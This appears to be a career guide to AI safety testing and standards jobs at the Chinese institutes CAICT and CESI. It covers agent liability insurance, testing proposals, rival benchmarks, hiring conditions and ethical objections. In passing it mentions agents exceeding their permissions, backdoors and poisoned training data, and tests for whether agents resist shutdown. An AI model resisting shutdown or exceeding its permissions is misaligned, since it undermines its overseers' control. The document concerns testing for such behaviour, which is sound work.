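Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, argued at a finance conference in October 2026 that a model's behaviour changes quickly from version to version, so a one-time test can't support conclusions about its long-term safety. He also said that AI risks were moving from "saying the wrong thing" to "doing the wrong thing" and had begun to cause financial losses, as 凤凰AI研究院's *信通院副院长敖立* (2026) reports.

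Ao argued that safety measures can reduce a risk but not eliminate it, and that insurance can turn the remaining risk into a cost that a company can plan for. CAICT has been working on such insurance with the insurer PICC Property and Casualty and the reinsurer China Re P&C. Since September 2026, CAICT and PICC have taken one company's AI agent, sold as a "digital employee", through the whole process from risk assessment to taking out liability insurance. They have also set up ways to monitor the agent while it is insured and to find the cause if something goes wrong.

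For insurance, CAICT's staff have to describe each risk by what triggers it, how often it happens and how much harm it does. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and makes a mistake in one of every 5,000 payments, and each mistake costs 10,000 yuan on average. The expected loss is 2 yuan per payment, so the insurer has to charge more than that. If an update triples the error rate, the expected loss rises to 6 yuan, and an insurer that charges 3 yuan based on the old test will lose money.

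An insurer couldn't work out any of this from a safety score of 90%, which is presumably why Ao thinks general benchmarks can't be used directly to set insurance prices. He also pointed out that many products now depend on similar underlying models. One fault could therefore cause losses in many industries at once, and the insurer would have to pay all those claims together.

The pilot is small, with one product, but it could improve the incentives for testing. A company that wants a certificate may prefer an easy test, while an insurer that relies on one may have to pay for faults the test missed. The insurer therefore has a reason to want difficult tests and to repeat them after each update. This would work less well for catastrophic risks, because the damage could far exceed what any insurer can pay.

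Hu Naying (呼娜英, 2026), deputy head of the safety governance department at CAICT's AI institute, wrote *AI越界警示* for the state news agency Xinhua. In it, she calls for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release. She says developers should also have a model reassessed after a major update, or when it gets new tools or wider permissions. She wants testers to check what a model can do and whether it stays within its limits, and to retest it after the developer fixes any faults. She accepts that methods for testing high-risk autonomous abilities and monitoring models after release still need work.

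If the government required this, CAICT testers would have much more influence, because companies could no longer avoid a test by not registering. For now it is only a proposal, and Hu doesn't say who should do the testing or whether anyone could stop a release. Her position still matters to job seekers because she helps run the department where much of CAICT's safety work happens, and she is publicly asking for the kind of test that many people in AI safety want.

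Some officials outside MIIT also see a shortage of testing. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of CAC's data and technology support centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who describes a system of company self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. CAICT could do the third-party checks, but other institutes will want that work too.

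On 19 November 2026, CAICT's AI institute warned that some organisations were falsely using CAICT's name to sell assessments of AI dataset quality, for example as a way to qualify for sending data abroad. CAICT said that it had authorised nobody to do this and that it doesn't promise clients a particular result, according to 澎湃新闻's *中国信通院人工智能研究所* (2026). The warning is about datasets, so it isn't evidence of fake safety certificates for models. It does show that clients commission CAICT's ordinary paid assessments, and that CAICT takes between a month and six weeks on average to produce a report.

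### A rival benchmark from the same ministry

In July 2026 the national industrial information security centre, another MIIT institute, began to build its own safety benchmark. It invited companies and experts to help and argued that current frameworks don't meet the complex needs of safety governance. CAICT's benchmark was more than two years old by then, so the criticism presumably applies to it too.

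The new benchmark covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human oversight with automated stress tests and fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of odd or broken inputs to see what goes wrong. According to Chen, the benchmark will include 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025 also has 31 risks in five categories, so the centre is probably building its tests around that standard. A company could then use them to prepare for CAC's review. That would make the benchmark a serious competitor to CAICT for companies that mainly want to show they follow the rules, but it would probably contain little about loss of control, which isn't among the standard's 31 risks.

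## Getting a job there and judging whether to take it

Searches found no recruitment notices from CAICT or CESI for 2025 or 2026, so their exact entry conditions and pay are unknown. Both may well advertise on their own websites or through university career offices, so those are the first places to look. Notices from similar public employers give some idea of what to expect, as does a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers.

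### Choosing the work and the department

It makes sense to choose between policy research, standards and testing before choosing an institute.

Policy research jobs are mostly at CAICT, where staff write reports and help the ministry draft documents. But someone who applies to CAICT without naming a department could end up in work that has little to do with AI. Recent CAICT items on DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, include phone shipment figures for September 2026 and a report on the wireless economy. Someone who cares about AI safety should aim for the AI institute, and if possible its safety governance department.

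CESI is the better choice for work on national standards, and CAICT for work on the ministry's industry standards. Much of the work is probably administrative, such as arranging meetings, sorting comments and getting 41 organisations to agree on wording. It would suit someone patient who enjoys debating the definitions of terms like "controllable".

Testing work suits people who can program, especially now that CAICT tests agents as well as chatbots. The places to look are CAICT's AI institute and AICTAE, the ministry laboratory that CAICT manages. CESI also tests models, but a job there may focus more on performance than safety.

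### Entry conditions

In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* listed CAICT among the Chinese think tanks where someone could research AI governance, but didn't mention CESI. According to 80,000 Hours, graduates of top Chinese universities such as Peking, Tsinghua or Renmin have the best chance of getting the most influential jobs at such places. Employers typically prefer a first degree in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to one in the humanities, and a postgraduate degree in public policy makes a candidate stronger still.

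This advice is about think tanks and university departments in general, and 80,000 Hours calls its review a "shallow investigation". 80,000 Hours also hasn't looked into science and technology policy jobs inside the Chinese government, which may be closer to some of CAICT's work than an ordinary think tank job.

80,000 Hours warns in its review that more than six months of study abroad may disqualify people from certain public-sector roles, "such as police positions in the public security or judicial administration systems". The warning doesn't mention CAICT or CESI, and neither is a police body, so someone with a foreign master's degree should ask the institutes whether they accept it rather than assume they don't.

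Three other public employers published conditions for new graduates in 2026: 国家移民管理局 (the National Immigration Administration), 北京市科委、中关村管委会 (Beijing's science and technology commission) and 国家自然科学基金委员会 (the National Natural Science Foundation).

| Employer | Posts | Degree | Political conditions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration administration | 16 with police rank, at an IT research institute and a service centre | Depends on the post | Support for the Communist Party's leadership | Chinese nationality, a degree from a university in China, usually aged 38 or under |
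| Beijing science commission | One at a centre for medical technology | Master's or higher | Party membership | Aged 38 or under, a pass in an English test, no failed or retaken courses |
| Science foundation | Three in general management | Doctorate | Party membership | Good organisation and communication |

The immigration administration's rule on Chinese degrees is consistent with the warning about police jobs, because its recruits, even those at the IT institute, become police officers. The other two employers are probably better guides to CAICT and CESI, though neither does similar work.

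Candidates for CAICT or CESI should be prepared for posts that require at least a master's degree and perhaps set an age limit. It's worth finding out early whether a post requires Party membership, because joining can take years.

Residence rules are also worth checking, because people from outside Beijing usually need a Beijing residence permit (户口, *hukou*) for full access to local services such as state schools. The immigration administration and the science commission require graduates from elsewhere to meet the city's settlement rules, but the science foundation accepts graduates from anywhere in the country.

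A postdoctoral post may be a route into CAICT or CESI for someone with a doctorate. CCID (赛迪研究院), another research institute under MIIT, recruits postdocs from across China and trains them jointly with universities including Tsinghua, Renmin and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, according to its *2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告* (2025). It has over 2,600 employees, more than 53% of whom have a master's degree or doctorate. A candidate could ask whether CAICT or CESI has a similar arrangement for postdocs.

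New graduates could also look for research assistant posts. In May 2026 MIIT and eight other bodies called for more of these posts for that year's graduates. They include postdocs and jobs supporting research projects, running laboratory equipment or helping turn research into products. If CAICT or CESI offers such a post, it would let someone experience the work before committing to it.

### Applying and progressing

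Students should start looking about a year before they graduate. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which competes for some of the same people, opened applications on 20 August 2025 for students graduating as late as October 2026. The Beijing science commission uses a written test and interviews five people for each job. CAICT and CESI may do something similar.

A candidate for a testing job could bring a small work sample. For example, they could ask an open model 500 questions, calculate its responsibility and safety scores, and show how the result would change if each type of risk had its own pass mark. A candidate for a standards job could take a TC260 draft that is open for comment and rewrite a vague requirement so that a company could check whether it complies.

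Job security also depends on the type of contract, which can differ even within one office. Some jobs at Chinese public institutions are established posts (事业编制), which belong to the institution's official staff quota and are usually more secure. Others are on ordinary contracts, sometimes with a company that the institution owns.

Companies probably pay more than either institute, at least for people who can build and test advanced models. According to China Daily's *Spring recruitment season highlights surging demand for talent in AI roles* (2026), China had about twelve times as many AI job postings in the first two months of 2026 as a year earlier. This also means that a tester who dislikes CAICT should be able to find work elsewhere.

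New CAICT staff may also have to move to a new site that CAICT plans in Tongzhou, in the east of Beijing. According to the tender notice, it will have about 286,000 square metres of floor space, and the contract is worth an estimated 2.45 billion yuan. The central government is paying for the whole project. The local authorities approved it in 2025, and construction should take 929 days, so the site probably won't be ready before 2028. It isn't clear which departments will move there.

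There is little public information on how people progress after they join. Senior staff such as CAICT's Hu Naying and Ao Li and CESI's Liu Xiangang can evidently argue for ideas in public or hold committee posts. But it is unclear how long the three took to reach their positions, or where people usually go when they leave.

### Is there really an inside track?

80,000 Hours believes that because most think tanks and university departments in China are affiliated with the government, they can inform policy more directly than many American and British think tanks. CAICT and CESI fit this description well, as their role in drafting shows.

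However, neither institute belongs to CAC, which has the most power over public AI services. Much of the institutes' daily work is also routine certification, in which employees apply existing rules.

The best evidence of influence would be a case in which a named employee proposed a change and the final rule included it, but no such case is publicly known. The closest is YD/T 7173-2026, the risk management standard, which CAICT proposed and MIIT approved. CAICT can clearly get a new standard through the ministry, but this is only a recommended standard, and MIIT might have approved something similar without CAICT. A passage on long-term risks disappeared from TC260's requirements even though CESI was the first drafter, which suggests less influence.

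An ordinary employee probably has the most influence over details, such as the questions in a test, the pass mark or the wording of an official interpretation. These details can matter a lot. A tester who persuaded CAICT to check whether agents resist shutdown could affect what many Chinese developers measure, without a minister's involvement. Changing China's overall policy on advanced AI would probably take many years and a lot of luck.

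80,000 Hours is cautious about the wider field of coordination between China and the West. It lists four conditions for a large impact:

- The person is in a position to influence key decisions at the right time.
- They have the judgement and expertise to improve those decisions.
- Advanced AI turns out to have major upsides or downsides.
- The problems of coordination are solvable but wouldn't solve themselves.

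If they were independent and each had an even chance of being true, all four would be true one time in 16. 80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this path to have little impact, but still recommends it to some people because the impact could be very large if everything goes well. A modest goal at CAICT may have better odds. A tester who finds a dangerous fault and gets the developer to fix it has done some good even if China and the West never reach an agreement.

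### Costs and ethical objections

For many people, the most serious objection will be that the work supports censorship. GB/T 45654-2025 requires at least 400 test questions about content that violates "socialist core values". Some of these are about terrorism or pornography, which companies elsewhere also filter, but others are about subversion and separatism. A tester who improves those on subversion and separatism helps stop chatbots from discussing politics freely.

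The argument that somebody else would write the censorship questions anyway is convincing only for a candidate who would bring something unusual to the safety work, such as experience in testing agents for deception, while doing the censorship work no better than anyone else. Without such an advantage, the candidate might be just as replaceable in the safety work, and then taking the job would achieve little.

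Another objection is that MIIT promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it. A CAICT certificate helps a company sell its product, and companies that sell more have more money to build stronger models. This doesn't bother people who think Chinese AI will advance at the same speed regardless, but anyone who thinks slower progress would be safer has reason to take it seriously and to prefer tests that companies can fail.

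It isn't clear how freely staff at either institute can publish or disagree in public. Hu Naying's article for Xinhua suggests that a manager at CAICT can ask for stricter testing. Criticising CAC or naming a model that did badly would be much riskier, particularly as CAICT usually keeps bad results anonymous. 80,000 Hours warns against acting alone in a field where one person's mistake can harm everyone. For example, a tester who leaked a failed result might warn the public about one model but lead ten companies to stop registering for tests.

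The job could also make it harder to work abroad later. 80,000 Hours has heard that a background in China, possibly even a visit, could exclude people from some Western government jobs. It expects more trouble for people who worked at organisations affiliated with the Chinese government than for those who worked for foreign media. Matthew Pottinger, for example, was a journalist in Beijing from 1998 to 2005 and later became US deputy national security adviser. CAICT and CESI belong to a ministry, so his career is weak evidence that their staff could do the same. CESI's employees may also have to explain their contact with TC28 members from the Chinese military.

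Returning to study in Britain or the United States could also be difficult. Since September 2020 Chinese students have needed security vetting to study AI at postgraduate level in Britain, and the US authorities have increased their scrutiny of Chinese researchers' backgrounds. Both apply even to people who have never worked for a ministry, but a job at CAICT or CESI is unlikely to help.

### Other employers

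The **Shanghai AI Laboratory** (上海人工智能实验室) is probably the closest alternative for a tester. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* credits both it and CAICT with all the core functions of a foreign AI safety institute. The laboratory is also much more open about how it hires. Its call for 2026 graduates offered more than 100 posts and accepted foreign degrees on the same terms as Chinese ones. Applicants took a written test, then three or four interviews. The laboratory wanted firm believers in AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), so its culture may be more ambitious than a ministry institute's.

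The Shanghai AI lab has also hired for safety-related work. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI lab launches 2025 spring campus recruitment* (2025) lists trustworthy AI as one of the fields and mentions internships that could lead to full-time jobs. Someone who wants to publish research on dangerous capabilities should probably try the lab before CAICT.

**Tsinghua University** is better for diplomacy and policy advice. The dean of its Institute for AI International Governance chairs an expert committee on AI governance that the science ministry set up. Most members of its Center for International Security and Strategy are retired officials, and 80,000 Hours considers that centre particularly influential. A young researcher there may meet people with more political influence than anyone at a CAICT test bench, but will do little testing.

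Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, would suit someone who wants to work in English and compare China's AI policy with other countries', though it has no ministry backing.

**Company safety teams** can change a model before its release, which CAICT can't. 80,000 Hours recommends them mainly where the leadership already cares about the risks, because a new employee will find it hard to change attitudes. It also warns that such a job may simply speed up AI development. Some companies also advertise compliance jobs for lawyers, under titles such as "AGI Legal Counsel". Huawei, SenseTime and Zhipu are under US trade restrictions, which could make it harder for someone who has worked there to work with American partners later.

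### What a foreigner can do

A foreigner is unlikely to get a staff job close to policy at either institute. According to 80,000 Hours, citizenship matters most in jobs that involve working closely with the Chinese government. No public rule bars foreigners from all work with sensitive government information, but they probably wouldn't be hired for it, and China's State Secrets Law exposes them to serious legal risk. China introduced the K visa in October 2025 to make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to work there. The visa may help with a job at a company or university, but it doesn't solve the secrecy problem.

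International standards meetings are a more realistic option. CESI is the Chinese contact point for many committees of the international standards bodies, so its staff regularly work with foreign experts. A foreign engineer can ask their country's standards body to nominate them to the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. There they could propose, for example, a common way to report how often an agent exceeds its permissions. Employees of Microsoft, Siemens or Amazon in China may also be able to take part in TC260's working group on AI security, because their companies are members.

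*Expression of Interest to join*, a listing on an effective altruism website, also invites people to volunteer, intern or collaborate on research with CnAISDA, the network that includes CAICT. This might lead to a project with CAICT, but an applicant should ask which member they would work with.

There are also research posts elsewhere in Beijing. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Prospective PhD or Postdoctoral Researcher in AI Security* (2026), an English-language advertisement for places at its computer network centre, is open until 28 June 2027. Foreigners should check their eligibility before preparing an application.

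### Questions to ask before accepting

A candidate with an offer could put these questions to the future manager, and the more awkward ones to someone who has left:

- Is this an established post or an ordinary contract, and does it come with a Beijing residence permit?
- How much of a normal week goes on paid certification, and how much on political content?
- Which test or clause did a junior member of the team propose last year, and did it reach the final version?
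- Who sees the result when a model does badly, and does the team test it again after the developer fixes it?
- Can staff publish under their own names, and who has to approve the text?
- Will the job involve state secrets? If so, what limits will there be on foreign travel, and on taking another job afterwards?
- Can an employee refuse a project on ethical grounds without damaging their career?
- Where did the last three people who left the team go?
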